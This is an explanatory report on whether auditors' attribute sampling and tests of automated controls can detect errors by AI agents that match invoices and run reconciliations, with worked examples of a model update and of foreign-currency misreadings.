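# Can sample-based internal control testing detect failures in AI agents handling financial processes?

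## Financial controls, how they are tested, and what an AI agent changes

A financial control is a routine step that prevents errors and fraud in a company's accounts or detects them soon after they occur. Before the company pays a supplier, for example, a clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order (what the company asked for) and the goods receipt (what actually arrived). Accountants call this a three-way match. A manager with budget authority then approves the payment. At the end of the month, someone reconciles the accounts, which means comparing two records of the same money, such as the cash ledger and the bank statement, and explaining any difference. Companies also split work between people so that nobody can both make an error and hide it. Michigan Tech's *Key Internal Control Activities*, a guide for university staff, recommends, for example, that one employee receive cash,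 another prepare the deposit and a third reconcile the deposit with the cash received.

Matching and approval are preventive controls, because they stop wrong payments before they are made. Reconciliation is a detective control, because it catches errors afterwards. These and many other controls make up a company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that give reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable.

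Companies have begun to give some of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools and company data to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Companies and their auditors usually test a control by examining a few dozen of the times it operated. This method developed around controls run by people or fixed programs, and whether it suits agents depends a good deal on how agents fail.

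### Who tests controls, and why they report on them

US law has required companies to keep internal accounting controls since 1977, but for a long time outsiders learned little about them. An auditor who found bad controls could "audit around" them by checking the accounts more, according to *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, written in 2006 by a board member of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. The company had no particular reason to fix the controls.

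After the accounting failures at Enron and WorldCom, Congress changed this by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the act has two main parts, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Section 404(a) requires the management of every public company to assess its ICFR as of the end of each financial year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's external auditor, an independent accounting firm, to attest to that assessment. Small companies are exempt from 404(b), as are some larger ones with little revenue, and "emerging growth" companies are exempt for up to five years.

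The exemption may soon widen. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, proposed to require the auditor's attestation only for companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years of reporting history. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) puts these at 19% of public companies and 93.5% of the value of all publicly held shares. At the other 81%, only management would have a duty under section 404 to judge whether an agent's control works.

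Management often gives its own testing to internal auditors, employees whose job is to check the rest of the company. The external auditor may use some of their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created, sets the rules for this in *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of ICFR. The external auditor can use more of the work if the internal auditors are more competent and objective, but should do more of the testing directly when the control is riskier.

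The external auditor looks for material weaknesses. A material weakness is a control deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to investors. A single material weakness obliges the auditor to issue an adverse opinion on the company's controls, even if the accounts are correct, because a material weakness requires only a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement.

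### Testing the control and testing the accounts

Auditors test both how a control is designed and how it operates. Suppose a company's three-way match lets through any invoice within 20% of the ordered price. A clerk could perform that match faultlessly all year and still pass large overcharges, because the control is badly designed. Now suppose the limit is a sensible 2%, but the clerk approves invoices late on Fridays without opening the order. The control then fails in operation, even though its design is sound.

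A test of design establishes whether the control would work if everyone followed it. Auditors often do this with a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records and question the people who handle it. A test of operation establishes whether the control runs as designed, and whether the person running it has the necessary authority and competence. The PCAOB ranks the available methods by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking people produces the weakest evidence and is never enough alone. Watching them work produces stronger evidence, followed by inspecting documents and then by re-performance, in which the auditor independently repeats the control to see whether the result is the same.

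A deviation is any time a control does not operate as prescribed, even if this causes no error in the accounts. ICFR offers reasonable assurance, not certainty, so a control can have a few deviations and still count as effective.

A substantive test checks the accounts rather than the controls. For example, the auditor uses outside evidence to check that the company really owed the $500 it recorded as an expense. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the standard on how auditors respond to risk, auditors cannot conclude from correct amounts that the controls worked. If the Friday clerk approves invoices unread but suppliers happen to bill correctly, there is no misstatement for a substantive test to find.

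The PCAOB also requires some substantive testing of every significant account, however good the controls look. The auditor may use the same transaction for a control test and a substantive test, which is called a dual-purpose test. The PCAOB recognises that substantive tests alone may not be enough where a company starts, records and processes its transactions only electronically, in which case the auditor has to test the controls as well. A payables department run largely by an AI agent could easily fit that description.

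The period that control testing covers also matters, and it will matter more with agents. The auditor's opinion on ICFR applies to the last day of the financial year, and the PCAOB asks for evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period, which may be shorter than the year. If the auditor wants to rely on a control to reduce substantive testing in the financial statement audit, they need evidence that it worked throughout the period of reliance. Neither conclusion covers the next year, and every auditor's report on ICFR has to warn that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

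### AI in finance departments in 2026

In June 2026 Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff, described AI as already embedded in several parts of financial reporting. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* lists journal entry processing (handling the individual records that make up the ledger), the financial close (finalising the books at the end of a period) and variance analysis (explaining why figures differ from the budget or the previous year). In November, O'Bannon (2026) reported in the trade press article *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* that AI had moved on to the estimates and judgments that external auditors review.

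COSO is a joint committee of five accounting and finance bodies, and companies commonly judge their controls against its framework. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes two uses of AI that are closer to this report's subject. One is the automatic matching of supplier invoices to purchase orders. In the other, agents pull figures from the ledgers, run reconciliations, assign follow-up tasks, escalate exceptions and compile the results for a person to review.

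COSO offers these as illustrations of what the technology can do, and FEI names no companies and writes about AI in general. So there is fairly good evidence that finance departments use AI, but little evidence on how many let an agent run a control from start to finish.

### What an accounts-payable agent does

Accounts payable is the department that pays suppliers. An agent there would typically handle an invoice in four steps, and something can vary at each step.

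The agent first extracts the supplier's name, order number, quantities, prices, tax and currency from a scan or PDF of the invoice. The result depends on the model version. When the vendor replaces the model, the new one may read untidy scans more accurately but European number formats less accurately, so that 1.250,00 euros becomes 1.25. The company may not know that the model has changed. COSO lists limited visibility of model updates among the risks of buying AI from a vendor.

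Next the agent retrieves the order and the goods receipt from the purchasing system, and the data it retrieves can vary. A supplier may have two open orders for the same part, the warehouse may have recorded only half of a delivery, or an engineer may have changed the connection the agent uses to search. The agent will then compare the invoice with the wrong document, even though its model and instructions have not changed.

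The model makes the comparison by following the prompt, the written instructions that the company gives it. The prompt might include rules to accept price differences of up to 2% and to convert foreign currencies at the rate on the invoice date. A fixed program would have these rules in code, but a model has to interpret them from sentences. An employee who rewords the sentence about freight charges may accidentally change how the agent treats discounts.

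Last, the agent approves the invoice for payment or refers it to a person. A language model builds its output piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from the likely ones. Most invoices are clear enough that this randomness doesn't change the decision, but the agent might approve a borderline invoice on one run and refer it on the next, even with the same model, prompt and data.

These kinds of variation can also occur at steps other than those where they appear above; a new model version, for instance, can alter all four. Some should worry an auditor more than others. Random errors at a steady rate are familiar, since clerks make occasional slips too. A changing error rate is a harder problem. Ten clerks do not all become careless on the same morning, but if one model handles every invoice, a single update can degrade the whole department's work overnight. Errors that cluster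 on one kind of invoice are less specific to AI, since clerks also struggle with unusual invoices. However, a clerk who is unsure may well ask a colleague, while an agent may approve the invoice without seeking help.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose a company's agent handles 120,000 invoices a year, 10,000 a month, worth $60 million in total. The auditor has set a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, which is the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The auditor has also set a tolerable misstatement of $3 million, which is the largest misstatement in the account that the auditor can accept without the financial statements being materially wrong.

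In case A, the agent mishandles 0.5% of invoices until the end of October. On 1 November the vendor updates the model, and the error rate rises to 12% and stays there.

In case B, the error rate stays constant over time but depends on whether the invoice is in a foreign currency. Foreign-currency invoices make up 2% of the items and, because they tend to be large, 20% of the value. The agent gets 60% of them wrong, but only 0.2% of other invoices.

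The table shows the consequences over a year, assuming that within each row the agent is equally likely to mishandle large and small invoices.

| | Invoices | Value | Error rate | Invoices mishandled | Value of mishandled invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, January to October | 100,000 | $50 million | 0.5% | 500 | $0.25 million |
| Case A, November and December | 20,000 | $10 million | 12% | 2,400 | $1.2 million |
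| Case A, whole year | 120,000 | $60 million | 2.4% | 2,900 | $1.45 million |
| Case B, foreign currency | 2,400 | $12 million | 60% | 1,440 | $7.2 million |
| Case B, all other invoices | 117,600 | $48 million | 0.2% | about 235 | $0.1 million |
| Case B, whole year | 120,000 | $60 million | 1.4% | about 1,675 | $7.3 million |

Measured over the year, both agents are comfortably inside the 5% limit. Both also have a serious fault, though not the same one.

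The agent in case A is failing at more than twice the tolerable rate on 31 December, the date the ICFR opinion refers to. This year's accounts are probably still safe, because the mishandled invoices total $1.45 million, and even if every dollar of them were wrong, the error would be below $3 million. A full year at a 12% failure rate would put $7.2 million of invoices in doubt.

In case B, $7.3 million of invoices are mishandled, which puts this year's accounts in immediate danger. Not all of those invoices are necessarily misstated, because a deviation can leave the recorded amount correct. The accounts would breach the $3 million limit if the amounts recorded for those invoices were too high, or too low, by about 41% on average. Booking euros as dollars would not usually cause an error that large, but booking yen as dollars would cause one many times larger.

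The auditor then picks a few dozen of the 120,000 invoices at random. In case A, about five out of six of those picked will date from before the update. In case B, a sample of 50 will contain one foreign-currency invoice on average. Can this kind of test reveal either fault, and if not, what would the auditor have to do differently?

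## How a sample supports a conclusion about a control

Auditors usually test a control like the invoice match by attribute sampling, which estimates how often the control fails. Each failure, or deviation, counts equally, whether the invoice was for $50 or $500,000. The auditor defines what counts as a deviation, sets a tolerable deviation rate and an acceptable risk of a wrong answer, calculates the sample size, then selects and examines the items. The arithmetic is simple, but its assumptions are less well understood, and an auditor who gets them wrong may dismiss a valid sample of an agent's work or draw too strong a conclusion from it.

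### Defining the deviation and the population

The auditor must define a deviation before looking at any items. *Audit sampling* (1983), an early guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gives the example of a company that requires staff to stamp each paid invoice "Paid". A missing stamp is a deviation on a paid invoice but not on a purchase order, which the company doesn't require staff to stamp. The auditor can also ignore requirements that don't matter for the audit. If a purchase order needs four signatures and the auditor thinks one is enough, the absence of the other three is not a deviation.

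For the accounts-payable agent, a deviation might be any approved invoice that was more than 2% above the ordered price, had no goods receipt, or was compared with the wrong order. Sometimes the auditor cannot tell whether the agent used the right order, perhaps because the company kept no record of which order the agent retrieved. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, the auditor should ordinarily count such an item as a deviation if there is no other way to test it.

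The auditor also has to define the population, the whole set of items that the conclusion will cover. In practice the auditor picks from a list, and the result applies only to the items on it. In the AICPA's example, if someone has removed vouchers from a filing cabinet, the auditor who samples from the cabinet learns only about the vouchers still in it. The auditor also needs a list in which the failure could appear. A sample of bills cannot reveal shipments that the company forgot to bill, and a sample of invoices that an agent approved cannot reveal invoices that it lost.

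The AICPA guide also covers controls that change during the year. An auditor who wants to rely on both the old and the new procedure for the whole year's sales can draw one sample from the whole year. An auditor concerned with the money customers owe at year-end, most of it from recent sales, may prefer to rely only on the new procedure and sample only the transactions that went through it. A new model version could reasonably count as a new procedure, but the auditor can treat it as one only if somebody at the company knows the version changed.

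### The tolerable rate and the accepted risk

The tolerable deviation rate depends on how much the auditor plans to rely on the control and on the other evidence available. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable when the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and the sample provides most of the evidence. If the auditor plans to rely on the control less, or has support from other tests, 10% or more might be reasonable.

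An auditor may also happen to pick only good invoices from a bad population, and so rely on a control that fails too often. The PCAOB mentions 5% to 10% as a level of this risk that an auditor might accept. Auditors usually express this as 95% or 90% confidence.

### From a clean sample to a rate below 5%

Suppose exactly 5% of the invoices contain a deviation. If the auditor picks one at random, the chance that it is clean is 95%. The chance that two are both clean is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that 60 are all clean is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. If the true rate is above 5%, a clean sample is even less likely.

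This reasoning underlies an example in AS 2315. If the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate being above 5% is acceptably low.

The same calculation gives the sample size for any other target. If p is the tolerable rate and r is the accepted risk, the auditor needs the smallest n for which (1 − p)^n is no more than r, which is log(r) / log(1 − p), rounded up. The table gives the results for samples with no deviations and the number of failures each rate would mean for an agent handling 120,000 invoices a year.

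| Rate to rule out | Items needed at 90% confidence | Items needed at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 12,000 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 120 |

Ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as high requires about ten times as many items. A few dozen items can therefore rule out frequent failures, but they can't show that failures are rare.

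The auditor can also use the sample result to calculate the upper deviation limit, the highest population deviation rate consistent with the sample at the chosen confidence level. If a sample of 60 has no deviations, the limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of finding none. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. If the sample has one deviation, the limit is the rate p at which there would be a 5% chance of finding at most one. Solving (1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 = 0.05 gives about 7.7%. Most auditors look these figures up. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces the AICPA's figures, lists the same two values, and 11.3% for no deviations in a sample of 25.

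In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who finds two or more deviations in a sample of 60 may conclude that there is an unacceptably high risk that the true deviation rate exceeds the tolerable rate of 5%. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but one is also too many, because the upper limit on the deviation rate is then 7.7% at 95% confidence and 6.4% at 90%.

A rule this strict often fails good controls. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of containing at least one deviation. Auditors who expect a few deviations therefore use a larger sample that allows for them. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which federal auditors use, sets a sample of 45 items if the auditor will accept no deviations, 78 for one and 105 for two, all at 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%. In the AICPA guide, the sample size grows quickly as the expected rate approaches the tolerable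 one. At 95% confidence, it rises from 59 items for an expected rate of zero to 93 for 1%, 181 for 2% and 361 for 3%. Testing an agent that makes mistakes at a low but steady rate could therefore require several times the usual sample, even if that rate is well below the tolerable one.

"95% confidence" describes how reliable the sampling and calculation procedure is. EGAP, a network of political scientists that publishes guides to statistical methods, explains that if someone repeated the random sampling and the calculation many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's error rate is below 5%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand. If the vendor has just warned its customers that the model misreads invoices, 60 clean invoices should reassure the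 auditor less than they otherwise would.

### Why the size of the population hardly matters

The calculation above does not use the total number of invoices, 120,000. The sample of sixty is therefore not too small merely because it covers one invoice in 2,000, though many people at first think it must be.

It used the binomial model, in which every pick has the same chance of finding a deviation. Strictly, this is true only if the auditor can pick the same invoice twice. When each invoice can be picked only once, every clean invoice removed makes the next pick slightly more likely to find a deviation. The hypergeometric model accounts for this. If D of N invoices have deviations, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N.

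If 6,000 of 120,000 invoices have deviations, the chance that a sample of 60 contains none of them is 4.603% under the hypergeometric model and 4.607% under the binomial. If five of 100 invoices have deviations, the binomial figure is the same, but the hypergeometric figure falls to 0.9% because the auditor has examined 60 of the 100 invoices. The binomial figure is therefore slightly cautious for a large population and very cautious for a small one.

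The AICPA's table also shows that the required sample barely grows once the population is large. With an expected rate of 1%, a tolerable rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 45 items from a population of 50, 64 from 100, 87 from 500, and 93 from either 5,000 or 100,000. So if an agent handles ten times as many invoices as the clerks it replaced, the auditor doesn't need a larger sample to support the same rate, although that rate now means ten times as many failures.

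### What audit firms do

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed sampling experts at the Big 4 and two other international firms. The five firms that gave figures usually plan for no deviations, mostly at 90% to 95% confidence, with tolerable rates of 5% to 10%. These settings give samples of 22 to 59 items.

The low end of that range fits a position that the large firms took soon after Sarbanes-Oxley. In *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004), nine firms wrote that, to provide a high level of assurance, a statistical sample of a frequent manual control would typically need to give at least 90% confidence that the deviation rate was no more than 10%. A sample of 22 items with no deviations just meets that standard.

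The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, found a wider range of sample sizes among the seven firms it reviewed for its *Thematic Review* (2023). For a control that operates many times a day, with no deviations planned, the firms' sample sizes ranged from 10 to 60, though they seldom used either extreme. Two firms let their auditors plan for one deviation by increasing the sample from 25 to 40. Six of the seven based their sizes at least partly on the AICPA's guide, which is still in print as *Audit Sampling* (2025). The seventh did not base its sizes on a statistical model.

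For controls that operate less often, firms take sample sizes from fixed tables based on how often the control operates. Samples this small provide little evidence on their own, even with random selection. The last column below, calculated with the hypergeometric model, gives the largest number of failures that a clean sample of the size in GAO's manual cannot rule out at 95% confidence.

| How often the control operates | GAO's sample size | Range across the FRC's seven firms | Failures a clean sample cannot rule out |
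|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly (52 times a year) | 5–9 | 4–11 | 22 of 52 with five items, 13 with nine |
| Monthly (12) | 2–4 | 2–4 | 8 of 12 with two items, 5 with four |
| Quarterly (4) | 2 | 1–3 | 2 of 4 |

GAO's manual classifies these tests as nonstatistical and their results as "not projectable to the population", and GAO relies on other evidence to compensate. For samples of 45 or more, however, GAO uses the formula to set the size, and auditors must select the items randomly or systematically.

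A sample's statistical guarantee depends more on how the auditor chose the items than on how the firm set the sample size. If ten randomly selected invoices show no failures, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 26%. That is a weak conclusion, but sixty invoices picked by eye don't support any conclusion at a stated confidence level. The firms' selection rules therefore matter as much as their sample sizes, and the rules are fairly loose. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias. Only one of those five requires a larger sample when auditors use it.

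Firms also differ on what to do after a sample fails. Two of the six told Christensen and colleagues that auditors can double the sample and accept the control if they find no further deviations. This raises the chance of accepting the control. If the true deviation rate is 5% and the auditor tests 45 items, that chance is 10% if the auditor stops there, but about 12% if one deviation leads to another 45 items. It is about 14% if the auditor tops the sample up to 78 and reads the result from GAO's table as if 78 had been planned from the start. GAO's manual forbids this. Auditors who want the option of a second stage can use a sequential plan, which sets the stages and their limits in advance to keep the overall risk at the intended level.

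### Why a changing error rate does not invalidate a random sample

The 60-item rule can apply to AI agents even though their error rates can jump and their errors can cluster. The binomial calculation behind the rule doesn't require every invoice to have the same chance of failure, or failures to be independent of each other.

But it does apply, as long as the auditor selects at random from a complete list of a finished period and recognises any deviation in the sample. Once the year is over, each of the 120,000 invoices either contains a deviation or does not, so the total is fixed, although the auditor does not know it. The only random event is the auditor's selection. EGAP explains confidence by imagining many repetitions, which here means drawing many samples from the same invoices, not having the agent process the year's invoices again.

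Under the hypergeometric formula, the chance that a random sample misses every deviation depends only on the number of invoices, the number of deviations and the sample size. When or why the deviations happened doesn't affect it, because every possible sample of that size is equally likely to be drawn. If there were 6,000 deviations, a random sample of 60 would have a 4.6% chance of missing them all, whether they were spread evenly over the year or a faulty update had put them all among November's 10,000 invoices.

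So the guarantee requires neither a constant error rate nor independent errors. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model works, whether the vendor changed it, or whether a thousand failures share one cause. Agents may also make the method easier to use. In 2004 the nine firms thought random selection might be impractical in tests of controls. But an agent's work normally leaves an electronic record, and picking 60 random rows from a complete list takes a minute.

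### Where the auditor still needs further assumptions

The guarantee covers only the average rate across the items that could have been selected, and auditors often want to conclude more than that.

They often want to say something about another period. GAO lets auditors do most of their control testing on the first nine or ten months of the year and then do limited extra work on the rest. A random sample from January to October contains no information about November, because no November invoice could have been in it. To extend the result, the auditor has to believe that the control carried on as before. That is often reasonable for an experienced clerk. It is much less so for an agent whose model the vendor can replace overnight. (The same belief in its strongest form, that a fixed program never varies, is what lets auditors test some automated controls on a single instance.)

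The auditor can avoid part of this problem by planning for the whole year from the start. In the AICPA's example, a company has issued 10,000 invoices by the end of October and expects to issue another 2,500. The auditor selects random numbers between 1 and 12,500, examines the selected invoices that already exist and returns for the others after year-end. Overestimating the total is safer than underestimating it, because the auditor can replace numbers that the company never used, but invoices numbered above the estimate have no chance of selection. Even then, the result is an average for the year, which may differ from the rate on 31 December.

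Non-random selection relies on a different assumption, that the way the auditor chose the items had nothing to do with where the errors were. With haphazard selection, nobody can check this. The traditional remedy is to enlarge the sample. Hall, Herron and colleagues tested this in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size to mitigate the influence of population* by having 142 people choose haphazard samples from two populations. In a summary of the research for practitioners, Hall and Herron advised auditors to rethink their heavy reliance on haphazard samples and to select randomly for critical work. This advice makes sense because a larger sample chosen with the same bias is still biased. In several of the audits that the FRC reviewed, the paperwork recorded a random selection when the team had chosen haphazardly, so a reader of the file would have believed the sample had a guarantee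 that it lacked.

Block selection, or taking runs of consecutive items, is worse for agents than for clerks. The AICPA warns that all the vouchers from three days of the year amount to a sample of three out of about 250 working days, however many vouchers there are. Suppose an agent got every invoice wrong on 12 of those days and none on the others, a rate of 4.8%. Three randomly chosen days would contain about 1,440 invoices but have an 86% chance of missing the problem. Independence between errors matters here because invoices from the same day tend to be right or wrong together.

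Very small samples also need outside support. If an agent performs a reconciliation every month and the auditor examines two of them, the conclusion about the other ten depends mainly on the assumption that the agent works in much the same way each time. If each reconciliation contains thousands of matches, the auditor may be able to sample individual matches instead, much as the AICPA lets auditors sample invoice lines rather than whole invoices. A random sample of 60 matches from the whole year would give much better evidence of how often the agent matches correctly, though it would not show whether the agent left any entries out.

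The last assumption is that the average failure rate holds for every kind of item. A tolerable rate of 5% allows 6,000 failures among 120,000 invoices, and the calculation doesn't require those failures to be spread across different kinds of invoice. If the agent got all 2,400 foreign-currency invoices wrong, that would add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

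## Choosing the kind of test: person, fixed program or AI agent

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to decide whether the control needs one. The auditor will usually examine between 22 and 60 invoices if a clerk matches them, but may examine only one if a fixed program does, and perhaps none the next year. An AI agent resembles the program in some ways and the clerk in others, so the auditor has to work out which similarities matter for the test.

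### Why one test can be enough for a fixed program

Auditors can test an automated control on a single instance, called a test of one, because a fixed program treats like cases alike. Suppose the three-way match is code that blocks any invoice more than 2% above the ordered price. If the auditor enters an invoice that is 3% too high and the program blocks it, the program will also block the next one like it, as long as nobody changes the code or its settings. The failure rate for that kind of invoice is either 0% or 100%, so testing one item is enough to determine which.

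Most programs have several branches, and the auditor needs an item for each branch that matters, so a "test of one" can involve four or five items. For the invoice match, the items might be an invoice within the 2% limit, one above it, one with no goods receipt and one in a foreign currency. The auditor can find the branches by reading the code or the system's documentation.

A single test item provides almost no evidence unless we can assume that like cases are treated alike. At 95% confidence, one clean item rules out only failure rates above 95%, by the same arithmetic that lets 60 clean items rule out a 5% failure rate. The agent in case A, which mishandles 12% of invoices after its update, would pass a one-item test 88% of the time.

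The PCAOB's AS 2201 gives no sample size for automated controls, but it allows the auditor to gather less evidence when a control carries less risk. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on an individual, provided the relevant general IT controls work. These are the company's controls over its technology as a whole, such as limits on who may change a program or access it. When the risk is low enough, a walkthrough of one transaction may be sufficient evidence that the control operated.

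But the PCAOB's risk factors also include the complexity of the control and the judgment needed to operate it. Unlike a program that compares two numbers, an agent that interprets a written instruction about freight charges needs some judgment, so the auditor can't call the agent low-risk merely because no person runs it.

### Reusing an earlier year's test

Auditors can sometimes even rely on an earlier year's test of an automated control. The PCAOB calls this "benchmarking", but "baseline reuse" is clearer here because a benchmark in AI is a set of test questions. The PCAOB allows this because entirely automated controls don't generally break down through human failure.

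Baseline reuse lets the auditor conclude that a control still works without repeating the earlier test of its operation, if two main conditions hold. The general IT controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. The auditor must also verify that the control itself has not changed since its last test.

This works better when the auditor can match the control to a defined program, the program rarely changes, and the company has a reliable report of when it compiled each program (turned the source code into a form that runs). An old compilation date is evidence that the code hasn't changed since last year. The auditor also has to consider the data the program uses, because a correct interest formula will give wrong answers if someone corrupts the table of interest rates. The auditor eventually has to test the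 control again, and how soon depends on the circumstances.

How an agent handles an invoice depends on its model, prompt, settings, tools and data, so it has no single compilation date. The company may control only some of these factors.

Vendor updates are the most obvious difficulty. The PCAOB considers baseline reuse especially effective for purchased software that the customer cannot modify, because changes are then unlikely. A company can't modify a vendor's hosted model either, but the vendor can, so the company can't assume that the control is unchanged just because it has no access. In one of COSO's example cases, a legal team used AI to find clauses in contracts, and a vendor's update to the text-recognition software made it less accurate. The team found the problem in its quarterly monitoring and reversed the update within 24 hours. But a similar fault that began just after a quarterly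 check could continue for almost three months before the next check.

The company has more control over prompt edits. COSO advises companies to manage prompts like other controlled settings, with a version history, approvals and a rollback plan. An auditor can then verify that nobody has edited the prompt since the last test, much as with code. If payables staff can reword the prompt whenever they like, the auditor has no baseline to reuse.

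Changes in input data can cause errors in a fixed program as well as an agent, but an agent often draws on more sources, some of them messy. COSO describes an operations team that used generative AI to combine shipping data from several carriers. When one carrier changed the structure of its data, fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports. An auditor who looked only at the model and the prompt would have found nothing wrong. The team added a nightly check that every expected field had arrived.

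Random output undermines baseline reuse even when the company changes nothing, because identical components don't guarantee identical decisions on borderline invoices.

Unfamiliar inputs are probably the hardest problem. They can affect fixed programs too. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed for positive amounts stops working when credits start to appear in the account. A programmer can find that faulty assumption in the code. In another COSO example, a procurement team used AI to extract discount terms from supplier contracts, and the tool read the unusual wording of a new template as "no discount". Nobody could have looked up in advance which wordings the model would misread.

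Even a change in the proportions of familiar inputs can raise an agent's error rate. In case B, the overall error rate is only 1.4% because foreign-currency invoices are 2% of the total. If the company buys more from abroad and that share rises to 10%, the overall rate becomes 6.2%, which is above the 5% tolerable rate, although the agent is the same. An auditor who correctly verified that the control had not changed, and so reused last year's result, would miss this increase.

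### What a pinned model restores

A company can reduce some of this variation by pinning the model, which means arranging with the vendor to keep using one named version. It can also keep the settings constant, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text.

| Source of variation | Does pinning the model and fixing the settings prevent it? | What the auditor still needs |
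|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Yes, until the vendor retires that version | Records of the version used for each invoice |
| An employee edits the prompt | No, unless the company locks the prompt as well | The prompt's change history |
| The retrieved data changes | No | Tests of the purchasing data and the connection to it |
| The model chooses at random | Mostly | Repeated runs on the same invoices |
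| A new kind of invoice arrives | No | Tests on that kind of invoice |

The table uses the word "mostly" because computers round the results of calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds from left to right and 0.6 if it adds the last two numbers first. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two continuations are almost equally likely, a small difference in the total can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then diverge.

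An agent makes many such choices in a row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent given the same input can use its tools in a different order from one run to the next. An unchanged agent can therefore pass a set of tests on Monday and fail the same tests on Tuesday. A speaker quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors, management prepare for AI impact on financial data* said that AI can give "wildly inconsistent outputs even from the same prompt". Both are general statements, not measurements of an invoice agent with a pinned model and a temperature of zero. A company could measure this fairly cheaply by running a few hundred old invoices through its agent ten times each and counting how often the decision changes. Differences in wording wouldn't matter if the agent approved or referred the same invoices each time.

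Even a perfectly repeatable agent, which treats the same invoice the same way every time, doesn't qualify for a test of one, because that test requires it to treat different invoices of the same kind alike. A fixed program does this because a 3% overcharge for bolts and a 3% overcharge for paint pass through the same line of code. In a model, the layout of the invoice or the phrasing of a freight charge might affect the result, and the auditor has no list of branches from which to test one item each.

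Pinning the model version would have prevented the fault in case A, because the agent's error rate rose when the vendor updated the model. In case B, the agent would still have misread foreign-currency invoices, quite possibly in the same way every time.

A company can reduce the need for sampling by giving the model less to do. COSO notes that conventional automation is sometimes more reliable than generative AI and carries less risk. For invoices, the model could extract the price and quantity from the PDF, and ordinary code could compare them with the order. The auditor could then test each branch of the comparison once and would need a sample only for the extraction.

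The same division applies to COSO's example of a reconciliation agent that posts a match only when its confidence score exceeds a set threshold. If code enforces the threshold, testing one item above it and one below shows whether the code works. Testing whether high-scoring matches are correct requires a sample, because that depends on the model.

All this assumes the auditor knows a model is involved. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents US audit firms, warns of "invisible AI" in everyday tools such as enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which many companies use for purchasing and accounting. An auditor could reuse last year's test of an ERP matching function without realising that the vendor has replaced its rules with a model. *Artificial Intelligence*, IT audit guidance from the accounting firm BDO, therefore begins with an understanding of the company's AI uses,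 systems and service providers.

### Treating the agent as a person

If an agent isn't a fixed program, the auditor might treat it like a human clerk. The auditor would then have to check the agent's "authority and competence", as AS 2201 requires for a person who performs a control. The PCAOB adopted that wording in 2007 with people in mind, but an auditor can try to apply it to an agent.

Authority limits designed for people apply quite well to agents. If a manager may approve invoices up to $10,000, the company can give an agent the same limit and enforce it in the payment system. The auditor can then inspect the agent's access rights and try one invoice above the limit. The auditor should also check who can change the limit. COSO recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its outputs, since one person with both powers could raise the agent's limit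 and then approve the larger payments.

Competence is harder to assess. In its rules on using other people's work, the PCAOB defines competence as attaining and maintaining the understanding and knowledge needed to perform assigned tasks ably. An auditor can judge a clerk's competence partly from the clerk's training, experience and answers to questions. A clerk who can explain how to convert euros can probably convert yen too. This inference is much weaker for an agent, which may explain currency conversion correctly and still record a yen amount as dollars. The auditor therefore has to judge the agent's competence by its results on the kinds of invoices it handles.

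Competence can also change suddenly. The PCAOB lists changes in the key people who perform a control as a risk factor, and a new model version is a change of that kind. The PCAOB also lets auditors reduce their testing in later years if what they learned from past audits leads them to assess the risk as lower. An agent's good results under one model version are weak grounds for reducing testing under the next.

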